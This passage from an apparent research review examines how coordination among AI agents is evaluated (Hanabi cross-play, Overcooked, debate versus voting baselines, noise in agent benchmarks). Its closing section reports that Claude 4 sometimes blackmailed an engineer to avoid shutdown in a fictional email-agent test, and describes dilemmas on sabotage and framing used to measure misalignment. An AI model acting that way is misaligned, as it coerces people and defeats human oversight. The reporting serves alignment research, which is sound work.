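where J is the team's expected score, π₁ and π₂ are the two agents' strategies, and φ(π₂) is the second strategy with its labels shuffled. Under shuffling, an agent that favours a 1-point lever matches its partner one time in nine even during training, while the 0.9 lever always matches. In Hanabi, the method shuffles the five colours.

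The researchers added other-play to SAD, then the strongest reinforcement learning method for Hanabi. They also tried an extra training task in which agents predict whether their own cards are safe to play or discard. They trained 12 models for each version, varying the seed and the network design:

| Training | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
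| SAD with card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The self-play scores differ by at most 0.16 points, so a paper that reported only those would have made the four methods look equally good. Other-play helps a lot but can't remove every convention. One agent trained with it used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", a convention that works however the colours are shuffled.

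### Unfamiliar situations or clashing conventions

Agents with compatible plans can still fail together if a new partner leads them into situations they never met in training, so a low cross-play score doesn't prove that their conventions clashed. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) shows this with a guessing game. Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses any one of several buttons. Each button has its own pair of bulbs, and lights the odd-numbered one for one animal and the even-numbered one for the other. Bob can always work out the animal from the bulb's number, so the pair needs no convention. Agents trained by self-play still failed with new partners, because each Bob had learned only the bulbs that his own Alice used. A Bob trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random got a perfect score with every partner.

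Gessler and colleagues suspected the same problem in Overcooked, a popular test in which two cooks prepare and deliver soup in a small kitchen. They collected situations that arose when agents from different runs played together, then used them as starting points for ordinary self-play. Agents from different runs still never trained together, so they had no chance to agree on conventions. These are the scores in the three kitchens where self-play agents had trouble with new partners:

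| Kitchen | Self-play | Cross-play | Self-play, varied starts | Cross-play, varied starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

Training from varied starting states closed most of the performance gap between familiar and new partners in two kitchens, and about 40% of it in the third. Most of what looked like poor coordination was therefore unfamiliarity with the situations that new partners created. A method that does well in the original Overcooked may have learned to handle unusual situations, which is useful but doesn't require agreeing with a partner on what to do.

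The group's new version of the game gives the cooks something to communicate. Only one of them can see which recipe to make, and in some kitchens that cook can reveal it to the other by pressing a button, at a cost. In the simplest such kitchen, the scores were:

| Training | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 154 | −55 |
| Self-play with varied starts | 156 | −17 |
| Other-play | 122 | 4 |
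| Fictitious co-play | 64 | 46 |

Self-play agents avoided the penalty for pressing the button by leaving ingredients on a counter as signals, but new partners misread the signals and delivered the wrong dishes. Training from varied starting states no longer came close to fixing the problem. It raised the cross-play score from 36 to 112 in one kitchen, where the agents had to infer the recipe from each other's actions. The new benchmark therefore still partly tests how familiar agents are with the states they encounter.

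Fictitious co-play, which trains an agent with many self-play agents and their earlier checkpoints, had the smallest gap and the best cross-play score. But that score, 46, is less than a third of what self-play agents scored with their own partners. As with robustness, a small gap can result from a low starting score.

### New seeds, new methods, new models and people

A partner can be unfamiliar to different degrees, and each kind supports a different claim.

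| Partner | What a good score supports |
|---|---|
| A copy from the same training run | The agent can do the task with a partner that shares its habits |
| The same method with a new seed | Success does not depend on conventions peculiar to one run |
| An agent trained by another method | The agent copes with habits that its own method would not produce |
| A different language model | The agent copes with a partner that had different pretraining |
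| A person | The agent can work with people like those in the study |

For language models, the second row requires a new training seed, because changing only the evaluation seed pairs the model with a copy of itself. Even with different training seeds, both models inherit behaviour from the same pretrained model, so this test is easier for them than for agents that learned a game from scratch.

An agent that plays well with partners trained from different seeds may still play poorly with people. Hu and colleagues asked 20 members of a board game club to play Hanabi with two bots. The self-play bot had averaged 20.99 with partners that differed from it only in their seed, but it averaged 9.15 with people. The other-play bot averaged 15.75 with people, beating the self-play bot's score on 15 of the 20 decks and tying on two.

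In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested all these kinds of partner except different language models. Their method adds training partners that lose points for entering certain situations, which pushes them to do the task in different ways. In one game, four agents must each reach a different one of four goals, which they can divide up in 24 ways. Ordinary self-play agents scored 990 with their own partners and 77 with partners from new seeds, while agents trained with the new method scored 982 and 957.

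The new method also did best on average with partners trained by other methods. In the original Overcooked, it scored highest in all five kitchens with 40 human participants, who didn't know which method they were playing with. Kang and colleagues chose its main settings separately for each kitchen, using experiments that measured cross-play, so the new-seed results probably overstate its performance somewhat. The human results are harder to attribute to this tuning, and they show that the agents work well with people in this game, though perhaps mainly because the agents can handle unusual situations.

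### A mixed team of language models

Language models already have knowledge of human conventions when they start a game, so they might adapt to unfamiliar partners more easily. In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models on Hanabi, mostly in teams of copies of the same model. They also put one Grok-3-mini, which averaged 14.9 in a team of its own copies, into teams of o4-mini, which averaged 11.3. The mixed teams scored between these averages. Ramesh and colleagues contrast this with traditional reinforcement learning agents, whose scores collapse with new partners, but they call the evidence preliminary. The mixed-team test covers one pair of models, both from 2025.

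The contrast is also less striking than it sounds. SAD agents reached 24 points by giving their hints meanings beyond the literal ones, so their score could fall a long way when a partner missed those meanings. A team that scores 11 or 15 may rely more on what hints literally say, which a new partner can understand just as well.

### One light bulb with two meanings

*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) uses much simpler games, which make it easier to see why a team fails. In Cat & Dog, Alice sees one of the two animals and Bob must guess which. A right guess earns the pair 10 points and a wrong one loses them 10. Alice can turn on a light for Bob, or leave it off, without losing points. She can also give up 5 points to remove the wall between them, which lets Bob see the animal and guarantees a total of 10 − 5 = 5. Either player can also quit, which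 earns the pair a point or less.

If Bob reads the light as Alice intended with probability q, signalling earns on average

10q − 10(1 − q) = 20q − 10

This exceeds 5 only if q is above 0.75. With a stranger, "on" is as likely to mean cat as dog, so q is 0.5 and signalling earns nothing on average. Alice should therefore remove the wall.

Most of the leading models signalled anyway. Gemini 3 Pro wrote in its reasoning that the choice of signal was arbitrary, then used "on" for cat. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, treated dog as the natural meaning of "on". Pairs of different models scored well below the guaranteed 5 points.

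Models in this study had mixed results with copies of themselves, although Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, summarise it as showing that leading models coordinate well with their own copies but poorly with other models. Gemini 3 Pro succeeded with itself in Cat & Dog because it always used the same signal. GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast often failed with their own copies in seven of the nine games. GPT-5.2 did worse when told that its partner was an identical copy. It then removed the wall about 5% of the time, down from about 75%, and otherwise turned the light on regardless of which animal it saw, which gave Bob no information.

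*Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) also reports that how well a model coordinates with copies of itself depends on the game. In most two-player games, copies that knew they were the same model did better than a game-theoretic baseline, especially when they had to choose the same action. Identical habits help two players choose the same action but can make it harder to choose different ones, and the open-weight models fell below the baseline in games that required different actions. Results were much less reliable in larger teams.

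More capable models don't reliably do better. Two small models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, usually removed the wall, while the newer GPT-5.6 Sol removed it much less often than GPT-5.2. A short instruction to avoid arbitrary conventions, shared by both players, helped in Cat & Dog, where the models then consistently took the safe 5 points. But in games where players can develop a convention during play, the same instruction made them too cautious to try.

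### Whether the two studies conflict

The Hanabi result suggests that mixing models is harmless, while the Cat & Dog result suggests that it is ruinous. Both can be true because a misunderstanding does less damage in Hanabi. A Hanabi hint carries true information even if the partner misses its hidden meaning, and one mistake in a long game has little effect on the score. In Cat & Dog, the whole score depends on one signal with no literal meaning. Hayler and colleagues also tested language models on a smaller version of Hanabi and found that most failures came from mismatched conventions. For example, one player assumed that every hinted card was meant to be played, and the other did not.

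The scoring rule also affects how successful mixed teams appear. Ramesh and colleagues let a team that loses its last life keep its points, while Hayler and colleagues note that earlier research usually gives such a team zero. A mixed team that reaches 13 points and then loses its last life therefore scores 13 under the first rule and 0 under the second. If mixed teams run out of lives more often, their apparent success could disappear under the stricter rule.

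Hayler and colleagues also object that the strongest Hanabi results relied on software that worked out which cards the models could be holding. The mixed teams had to keep track of this themselves, so the objection doesn't apply to them. But all the players in those teams received the same detailed instructions, which models from different developers would be unlikely to share. A full cross-play matrix of five or six models in Hanabi, scored under both rules and with separately written instructions, would show how much the two studies really disagree.

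### New partners and new scenarios at once

Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, describe a contest that held out both the partners and the situations. Twenty-five teams submitted agents for simulated social problems, such as haggling over prices, agreeing on a pub or organising a strike. They could practise on public scenarios, but the organisers scored the agents on 14 new ones with unfamiliar characters. Copies of the submitted agent made up most of the group in some scenarios, while in others a single copy joined characters with their own habits. The best agents then played with each other.

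The average score was 0.426 on a scale from 0 to 1, and only five agents clearly beat a simple baseline agent. Several participants reported much higher scores on the practice scenarios, which suggests overfitting. Because the partners and the scenarios changed together, the drop can't be attributed to the new partners alone. Separating the two effects would require testing old scenarios with new partners and new scenarios with old partners.

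Every agent in the contest also ran on the same language model, Gemma 2 9B, and the teams wrote only the surrounding code. This made the competition fair, but the unfamiliar partners differed in their instructions and not in their model. Cat & Dog suggests that differences between models are a serious obstacle in themselves.

### What MARSHAL's tests measure

Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *MARSHAL*, used reinforcement tuning to teach teamwork directly. They trained Qwen3-4B by self-play on noughts and crosses, a simple form of poker and a small version of Hanabi, using a variant of GRPO that assigns credit turn by turn and compares each player only with others in the same role. They then tested it on harder, related games. It played the competitive games against separate programs but played Hanabi with itself, so the 22.9% improvement on the harder version of Hanabi is evidence of generalisation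 to a new game with a familiar partner.

The paper's main claim is that the skills transfer to systems in which several agents solve problems together. Yuan and colleagues placed the model in two such systems, MAD, where agents debate an answer, and AutoGen, where they cooperate. These are the average accuracies on seven maths and science benchmarks, in per cent:

| Setting | Untuned | Tuned on all three games |
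|---|---|---|
| One agent | 60.7 | 62.8 |
| Debate (MAD) | 72.5 | 76.0 |
| Cooperation (AutoGen) | 79.1 | 82.2 |

The tuned model also improved by about 2 points when working alone, so only 1 to 1.5 points of the gain in each system could come from better teamwork. That estimate depends heavily on one benchmark, AQUA-RAT, which accounted for 85% of the solo gain. The untuned model scored 39.8% on it when working alone and 80.7% in debate, which suggests that the solo test failed to count many correct answers. Without AQUA-RAT, the gains are 0.4 points alone, 3.6 in debate and 3.3 in cooperation, which is more favourable to the claim of better teamwork. However, the largest single gain, 10 points on AIME in AutoGen, is a difference of three questions.

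Yuan and colleagues also sorted the debate system's errors on a science benchmark by cause, and found that the tuned agents ignored each other or drifted off the task less often. They report that training on cooperative games helps most in the cooperative system. But in that system, the version trained only on poker, a purely competitive game, and the version trained only on Hanabi, a cooperative game, both averaged 81.54%.

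Ramesh and colleagues make a similar claim for a model they tuned with GRPO on rated Hanabi moves. The tuned model raised the team's success rate from about 61% to 72% in a different game, where ten players must choose numbers that add up to a hidden target. That gain is too large to be chance, given 200 games in each of two repetitions. But again, all ten players were copies of one model.

To test whether tuning improves coordination, researchers could assign one AutoGen role to a model from another family and compare the untuned Qwen3-4B with the MARSHAL model in the other role, repeating this with several partners and training seeds. They could also test a third candidate, tuned on problems it solves alone until its solo score matches the MARSHAL model's, to separate better teamwork from better problem-solving. If the MARSHAL model did better with unfamiliar partners than both the untuned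 model and this third candidate, the claim about coordination would have good support. Whether the team is worth the extra computation compared with a single agent would be a separate question.

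## Teams of agents against one agent with the same compute

A team of agents makes many more model calls than one agent answering once, and extra calls can raise a score even if the agents never communicate. This may partly explain why even the untuned model in the MARSHAL study scored higher in a debate than alone. To find out how much the discussion itself adds, researchers need a compute-matched baseline, a simpler system that gets the same budget of tokens, samples or money as the team.

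### Four baselines for a team

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, sorts the baselines in published comparisons into four categories according to what each study matched.

| Category | Single-agent baseline | What a team's lead over it leaves uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| A | One greedy answer, for which the model always picks its likeliest next token | Whether extra samples or tokens alone would have produced the lead |
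| B | Several independent answers, usually combined by majority vote | Whether the team used more tokens, time or money |
| C | An agent with the same budget, such as equal thinking tokens or steps | Whether the lead would survive if another resource were equal |
| D | A full curve of accuracy against cost | Whether the content of the messages mattered |

A study can rarely equalise tokens, money, waiting time and tool use all at once, so *PACE* recommends that researchers choose which resources to match before they see the results. The match does not have to be exact. To demonstrate a gain, the team must beat a single agent that used at least as much. If a single agent does at least as well as the team with the same resources or fewer, coordination gave the team no advantage over the best single agent.

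Counting agents understates the cost of a debate, because the agents also read each other's messages. If K agents debate for T rounds and each reads the others' latest messages, the debate costs as many tokens as

K × T + (T − 1) × K × (K − 1) × r

independent answers, where r is the answer's share of the tokens in one call. Suppose five agents debate for three rounds, with a 400-token prompt and 100-token answers, so that r is 0.2. Their 15 calls cost as much as 15 + 2 × 5 × 4 × 0.2 = 23 independent answers. A vote among five answers is much cheaper than this debate, so beating that vote would not establish a gain from coordination.

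### A vote that looks like teamwork

Suppose an agent answers two-option questions correctly 60% of the time. If five such agents answer independently, the probabilities that exactly three, four or five are right are 0.346, 0.259 and 0.078, so the majority is right 68.3% of the time. Five agents that never communicated would therefore do as well as a team that scored 68%, so the team's 8-point gain over a single agent would not show that coordination helped.

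Researchers can't calculate a vote's accuracy from an agent's average accuracy alone, so they have to run the vote. Voting makes the agent's most common answer more likely to win, whether or not that answer is right. Suppose the agent is right 90% of the time on half the questions and 30% of the time on the rest, for an average of 60%. Voting raises the 90% to 99.1% but lowers the 30% to 16.3%, for an overall score of 57.7%.

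*PACE* cites Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), who tested debates among five agents on 14 combinations of model and benchmark. On average, a single answer scored 67.0%, the debate 71.5% and a majority vote 74.7%. The vote used the answers that the five agents had written before the debate began, so it used less compute than the debate. Discussion lowered the team's score by about 3 points compared with the vote, although comparing the debate only with a single answer makes coordination appear to add 4.5 points.

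Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gives a simple model of how discussion can do harm. In each round, discussion corrects a wrong agent with probability a and misleads a right one with probability b. If a share p of the agents are right, that share changes by

(1 − p) × a − p × b

Suppose that in each round a wrong agent switches to the right answer with probability a, and a right agent switches to a wrong answer with probability b. Accuracy p then rises when it is below a/(a + b) and falls when it is above. With a at 20% and b at 10%, the threshold is 67%, so agents that start at 50% accuracy rise to 55% after one round, while agents that start at 80% fall to 76%. The model treats a and b as constants, although a real agent is probably more likely to change its answer when most of the others disagree with it.

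### What remained of 123 apparent wins

*PACE* audits 516 team configurations from nine published studies. Five of the studies compared their teams with both a greedy answer and a sampled baseline, which gives 318 pairs of comparisons. The teams beat the greedy answer in 123 of these pairs, but they also beat the sampled baseline in only 70 of those 123. By the paper's estimate, 15 of the other 53 wins over the greedy answer were larger than sampling noise.

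In two studies that matched budgets, teams averaged 1.2 points below single agents. Kim and colleagues (2026) gave both sides the same number of steps on software tasks, and the teams led in 5 of 18 comparisons. Tran and Kiela (2026) gave both sides the same number of thinking tokens, and the multi-agent side led in 32 of 96. But half of those 96 comparisons involved a system that revises its own work in a single line of reasoning, which *PACE* would class as one agent. Without them, the multi-agent average in Tran and Kiela's study goes from 0.7 points below the single-agent average to 0.2 above it, so teams and single agents were about level on an equal budget of thinking tokens.

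Only one study in the audit compared full cost curves. Its two teams scored an average of 2.0 points higher than a single agent at roughly comparable cost, but the study did not match compute on each question, so *PACE* leaves both results undecided.

These counts show how often a change of baseline can reverse a conclusion, but they can't be used to estimate how often teams help in general. Six of the nine studies set out to audit multi-agent systems sceptically, one study supplied 180 of the 516 configurations, and the author chose the first five studies without a systematic search.

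*PACE* also reports a new experiment that directly measures how accuracy rises with the number of votes. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi drew 16 answers from Llama 3.1 8B to each of 250 MMLU-Pro questions. Five copies debating for three rounds scored 56.7% and used about 19,600 tokens per question, while a vote among 16 answers scored 58.1% with about 14,000. The 95% interval for debate's score minus voting's runs from −6.5 to +3.5 points, so debate could have a small advantage but probably not a large one. A system in which one layer of calls combines the answers from another did clearly worse than voting, by 7.2 points.

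Debate also made agreement a weaker sign that an answer was correct. After debate, all five agents agreed on a wrong answer to 16.4% of the questions, compared with 2.4% for five independent answers.

### How far apart two equivalent runs can be

Even against a fair baseline, a gain is weak evidence if it is smaller than the difference between two runs of the same system. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy (2026), in *How Much Coordination Gain Is Real?*, measured that difference on 100 simulated customer-service tasks from the τ²-bench benchmark. Claude Haiku 4.5 attempted each task twice. After a failed attempt, the software recorded the agent's last three actions in a shared store. One version of the system ignored the store, another gave the agent a summary of past failures, and a third warned the agent whenever it repeated a recorded action.

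On the first attempt the store is empty, so the version that ignores it and the version that issues warnings run with equivalent settings. Their conversations still differ because the simulated customer's wording varies and the agent responds to it. In the first full run, the version that ignores the store solved 21 tasks that the warning version failed, and failed 11 that the warning version solved. The gap was 10 points despite the equivalent settings. When the researchers repeated the experiment, each version solved 13 tasks that the other failed, so the gap was zero. The combined estimate of the gap is 5 points, with a 95% interval from −2 to 12.

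An even larger gap of 18 points appeared between the summary and warning versions, again before either had anything to share. It remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.012). The researchers suspected a side effect of the summary software, but the gap became −3 points in the second run, so they withdrew that explanation. Researchers with only one run could have published the 18-point gap as a benefit of their design.

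On the second attempt, when the store could help, all three versions solved 54% of tasks in the first run. The most direct test uses only the tasks that both compared versions had failed the first time. Each comparison had 28 to 35 such tasks, and on most of them the two versions again had the same outcome. That left 10, 8 and 17 informative pairs, in which one version succeeded and the other failed.

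The version without the store beat the summary version in 6 of 8 informative pairs and the warning version in 11 of 17. Neither result is significant at the 5% level in a two-sided sign test. With 8 pairs, one version must win all of them, since 7 wins to 1 gives p = 0.07. With 17 pairs, one version must win at least 13. These results therefore do not establish whether sharing past failures helped, hurt or did nothing.

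Kaliyev and Maryanskyy calculated how many tasks each version would need for an 80% chance of detecting a true gain from a starting score of 50%:

| True gain in points | Tasks, separate comparison | Tasks, paired comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,565 | 1,003 |
| 10 | 388 | 249 |
| 15 | 170 | 110 |
| 20 | 93 | 61 |

The public retail benchmark has 114 tasks, so one run of each version can detect gains of about 20 points or more. Comparing results task by task reduces the standard error, which lowers that threshold to about 15 points.

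The researchers looked up ten published coordination results, and seven were smaller than 12 points, the upper end of their interval for the gap between equivalent runs. This comparison is only a warning, because the ten results came from other models and tests, where the noise may be smaller. For example, the same three versions showed no gap on the first attempt at 30 airline tasks. Researchers therefore need to measure the noise in each study's own setting.

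### Removing or replacing the messages

To test whether interaction matters, researchers can keep the team and take away its messages. Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents*, did this in ALEM, a survival game in which three agents explore, gather materials, craft tools and fight. Some jobs need two or three agents to act at the same moment, and others need one agent to finish what another has started. The benchmark reports rewards for these jobs separately from rewards for ordinary progress. These are the scores on the hardest setting, as percentages of the maximum:

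| Model and change | Coordination reward | Ordinary reward |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 17.5 | 13.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, no messages | 5.3 | 11.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, less reasoning | 9.7 | 10.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 8.8 | 7.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B, no messages | 3.8 | 8.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B, no reasoning | 5.5 | 4.6 |

Removing messages cut both models' coordination reward by more than half but changed their ordinary reward much less, while reducing the models' reasoning lowered both. This suggests that messages helped the agents coordinate and did not only give them more text to think with, since losing that text should have hurt ordinary progress too. Agents also used the messages to propose shared targets, assign jobs and agree on timing, which fits this explanation.

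The separate scores also show differences between teams that their totals can hide. GPT-5.4 and Gemma 4 31B had similar totals in this setting (8.6% and 8.0%), but Gemma earned more than twice as much of the coordination reward (8.8% against 4.2%). GPT-5.4 made up the difference through ordinary progress.

Removing messages also shortens what the agents read and puts them in an unusual situation. A placebo avoids both problems by replacing each message with one from an unrelated conversation. *PACE* uses this control in a task where communication ought to be essential. Five agents must pick one of four candidates. All of them see four facts that favour the wrong candidate, and each also sees two of the six facts that favour the right one. These are the scores for Llama 3.1 8B on 200 problems, in per cent:

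| System | Score |
|---|---|
| Vote among 30 answers, each from partial evidence | 1.0 |
| Debate among five agents with partial evidence | 18.2 |
| The same debate with messages from other problems | 24.8 |
| Random guessing | 25.0 |
| One agent with all the evidence | 92.5 |

The debate and the 30-answer vote used almost the same number of tokens, so the debate's 17-point lead holds when compute is matched. But the agents did better when their messages were placebos about a different problem. In a further analysis, an agent whose four partners all named the wrong candidate abandoned that candidate 4% of the time in a real debate and 63% with placebo messages. Real messages seem to have reinforced the agents' first choice, while placebo messages led them to reconsider it. The agents also shared too little information. All five disclosed all their private facts in only 6% of problems.

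The placebo was imperfect because it used 48% more tokens than the real debate and the same four candidates' names appeared in every problem. But the result still means we can't attribute the debate's lead to the evidence the agents exchanged.

Messages can also influence behaviour without helping much. In *Communicating Plans, Not Percepts*, Hill, Koh and Jishnuanandh (2025) used reinforcement learning to train two small neural networks to reach two different goals on a grid. The agents sent each other a one-bit message at every step. One agent moved up 13.5% of the time after receiving a 0 and 4.5% of the time after a 1, but replacing every message with 0 lowered the success rate only from 89.4% to 88.6%. When the agents had a limited field of view, which should make sharing information more important, the same change lowered the success rate from 31.9% to 30.3%. Hill and colleagues take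 these drops as evidence that the messages help. If each condition were tested on a separate set of games, it would take about 12,000 games per condition to distinguish the 0.8-point drop clearly from noise.

### Comparing a group with shuffled copies of itself

Some groups of agents coordinate without sending messages, so researchers can't test for coordination by removing messages. They can instead scramble the record of the agents' actions in a way that destroys coordination but preserves as much else as possible. The scrambled records form a statistical null, which shows how the measurements would look if the agents had not coordinated.

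*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) used this approach on groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents. Each agent guesses a number, and the guesses must add up to a hidden target. The group learns only whether its total was too high or too low. If all ten agents react the same way, the total tends to swing from one side of the target to the other, so they need to react differently from one another.

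One shuffle swaps guesses between agents within each round. This preserves the total but breaks up stable roles, such as one agent always guessing high. Another rearranges short blocks of rounds, which preserves what the agents did at the same moment but disrupts how they adapted to each other over time.

Riedl looked for synergy, meaning information that two agents provide only in combination. Suppose two people each toss a coin and a lamp lights if the coins match. Seeing one coin gives no information about the lamp, while seeing both settles the matter. The equivalent question for the agents is whether two agents' current guesses jointly predict their next guesses in a way that neither guess does alone. A separate test measured how well three agents' guesses predict the whole group's next error. With 200 groups for each set of instructions, the two tests disagreed:

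| Instructions to the agents | Groups with significant synergy between pairs | Did three agents' guesses predict the group's error? |
|---|---|---|
| Plain rules | 37% | No |
| A persona for each agent | 44% | No |
| A persona, plus advice to consider what others might guess | 18% | Yes |

The groups told to think about each other ranked last on pairwise synergy, but only they passed the three-agent test. The choice of null model could also reverse a result. Riedl ran a version of the pairwise test that sorted guesses into three levels. When Riedl removed simple trends over time, synergy appeared under the other two sets of instructions but not in these groups (p = 0.99). When Riedl then compared the groups with simulated agents that follow a fixed search strategy and never coordinate, only the groups told to think about each other showed synergy (p = 0.025). Riedl considers the second comparison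 stricter because it removes patterns that agents would produce merely by following the feedback.

However, success rates did not differ significantly between the three sets of instructions. In a further analysis, synergy was associated with success only when the agents also provided overlapping information. This kind of test can detect interdependence in agents' behaviour, but interdependent agents may still perform poorly as a team.

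### Better diagnoses from worse calls

Reinforcement tuning can raise a team's score while making its members work together less well. In *Process-Supervised Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Reliable Clinical Reasoning*, Lee, Yates and colleagues (2026) trained a team to judge how strongly published experiments link a gene to a disease. A supervisor reads the abstracts of relevant articles and decides which of six specialist sub-agents should examine which article. It then reads their reports and chooses one of five classifications, from "definitive" to "no known disease relationship".

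The researchers used GRPO to train only the supervisor, with a reward for choosing a classification close to the experts'. They tested it on 220 cases from expert panels that had supplied no training cases. They also trained a single agent in the same way, which could look up full articles but had no sub-agents. A case counts as having correct calls if the supervisor sent exactly the right specialists to exactly the right articles. These are the results in per cent:

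| Qwen3 model size | Team accuracy, before and after | Single agent's accuracy after | Cases with correct calls, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters | 31.4 → 78.6 | 77.7 | 18.6 → 11.4 |
| 4 billion | 19.5 → 73.2 | 78.2 | 10.5 → 8.2 |
| 8 billion | 21.8 → 70.5 | 76.4 | 13.2 → 12.7 |

With the smallest model, the team's accuracy more than doubled even though its supervisor became worse at choosing specialists and the quality of the evidence the team collected fell by about half. Better coordination therefore cannot explain the gain. The single agent improved just as much, and the team beat it by two cases out of 220. With the larger models, the single agent was 5 to 6 points ahead.

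The supervisor may have learned to judge cases from the abstracts alone, or learned which classifications the experts use most. Before any training, even the far larger DeepSeek-V3.2 scored only 20.9%, which suggests that the main difficulty was matching the experts' use of the five categories. A baseline that always gave the most common classification would help test this.

Training also gave the supervisor little practice at working with its sub-agents. To save computation, Lee and colleagues did not run the sub-agents during training and instead gave the supervisor correct labels and summaries written by a clinician, so it did not encounter its sub-agents' mistakes until the test.

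Adding a reward for correct calls sharply raised the share of cases with correct calls, to 39.5%, 45.5% and 45.9% for the three sizes. Team accuracy was 75.0%, 73.2% and 71.8%. A single agent with a similar reward for finding the right evidence still did better at every size, scoring 78.2%, 78.6% and 79.5%. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue for the team because clinicians can check a separate report on each type of evidence. That may be a good reason to use a team even if it isn't more accurate.

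### Evidence that training can teach agents to interact

The clearest evidence comes from ALEM, though Tessera and colleagues trained small neural networks from scratch by reinforcement learning rather than using language models. On the hardest setting, the best method earned 5.6% of the coordination reward after 100 million steps of play and 17.6% after a billion. Ordinary reward rose only from 12.2% to 13.6%, so the extra training mainly improved joint work. Many of the coordination rewards require several agents to act together, so a lone agent could not earn them with any amount of compute. The result shows that reinforcement learning can teach teamwork where a task demands it, but not that a team would beat one agent at a job that one agent can do.

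For reinforcement-tuned language models, the evidence is less direct. In the MARSHAL study, tuning on games helped the model slightly more in a team than alone. Comparing the tuned and untuned models in the same team keeps compute roughly equal, provided tuning did not make the answers much longer. Running those teams with placebo messages would test whether better teamwork explains the extra gain. In the clinical study, rewarding correct calls taught the supervisor to choose specialists far more reliably, which is firmer evidence of a narrower skill.

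In theory, a trained team of specialists can also learn a task from fewer training examples than a single agent needs. Su and Wu (2026) analyse this advantage in *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Outperform?*. If the task splits into independent parts, the number of examples the team needs depends mainly on the hardest part. If each part depends on earlier ones, the difficulties add up and the team's advantage shrinks. By this analysis, teams have the greatest training advantage on tasks where their members least need to interact.

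## Alignment training tested in unfamiliar situations

Alignment training is further training meant to make a model behave well, for example by being honest and accepting human oversight. Developers can train a model on only a limited set of situations, but users will put it into many others. The claim that a model has learned to behave well is therefore a claim that its good behaviour generalises to situations outside its training.

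Nearly all of the safety training for Anthropic's Claude 4 consisted of conversations with a user. When Anthropic tested the model in a fictional scenario as an agent handling a company's email, the model sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) attributes this failure mainly to the difference between the training and the test, and compares several ways of correcting it.

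### Training on dilemmas or on advice

Their main test consists of three fictional dilemmas in which the model can blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The misalignment rate is the average share of runs in which it does so. The researchers worked with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, whose pretraining ended before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario, so the models can't have learned about it during pretraining.

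The team first tried to fix this by training on cases like the test. They had Claude generate tens of thousands of similar dilemmas, then fine-tuned Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the model had behaved well. This helped surprisingly little. The researchers then generated new answers with extra instructions in the prompt, such as an instruction to think carefully about the role of AI agents, and deleted the instructions before training. These answers discussed the ethics of the situation more, instead of just ignoring the chance to misbehave.

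Another dataset moved the dilemma from the model to the user. Someone asks for advice about a situation in which breaking a rule or evading oversight would achieve a reasonable goal, and the model gives a careful answer. These are the results for Sonnet 4:

| Supervised training added | Tokens of training data | Misalignment rate, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22 |
| Dilemmas like the test, good behaviour only | 30 million | 15 |
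| Dilemmas like the test, with ethical reasoning | about 29 million | about 3 |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 million | about 1 |
| Advice to users | 3 million | about 1 |

The last two models look equally good on the test alone, but their results differed in a separate automated audit covering a wider range of misbehaviour. Training on dilemmas did not reduce misaligned behaviour in the audit, even with the larger dataset. The model trained on advice had the best overall audit result.

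An ablation suggests that the advice data worked mainly because of the quality of the answers, rather than because the data differed from the test. In the last step of preparing the data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, a document in which Anthropic describes how Claude should act and why. Training on the answers without this rewrite gave a misalignment rate of 19%, hardly better than with no training.

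The two datasets differ in their situations and in how the team prepared the answers, so it is unclear which difference explains the audit results. Rewriting the dilemma answers in the same way as the other dataset's, then repeating the audit, would help separate the two effects.

The team also used the dilemma test to compare many versions of the training data, so the test was not held out from development, even though the advice data are out-of-distribution with respect to it. For instance, the 3% in the table comes from the best of several sets of extra instructions. Choosing the best result can't explain most of the fall from 15% to 3%, but it is a reason to give more weight to the audit.

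### Documents, stories and reinforcement learning

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on synthetic documents about the constitution, mixed with fictional stories about AIs that behave well. The documents resembled ordinary pretraining text and did not demonstrate how to answer a user. A short round of conventional fine-tuning followed. With a large set of documents and stories, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. These rates aren't comparable with those in the table, which average three dilemmas and come from a different training setup.

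Many of the stories described ordinary difficult conversations, and none were about blackmail. Adding about 12,000 of them to the other documents reduced misbehaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. A model might have learned to recite the constitution without acting on it, so the researchers compared the two abilities across their experimental models. Models that recalled more of the constitution also tended to blackmail less.

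All of these figures come from supervised training. Reinforcement learning entered the study in two experiments:

- The team prepared four versions of a small Claude model, three of which had studied the constitution documents, and then gave all four reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness. The versions that started out better aligned stayed ahead.
- The team trained an early version of Sonnet 4 on harmful requests, with and without descriptions of software tools and more varied instructions. The tools were useless for the requests, but including them made the model improve faster on the dilemma test.

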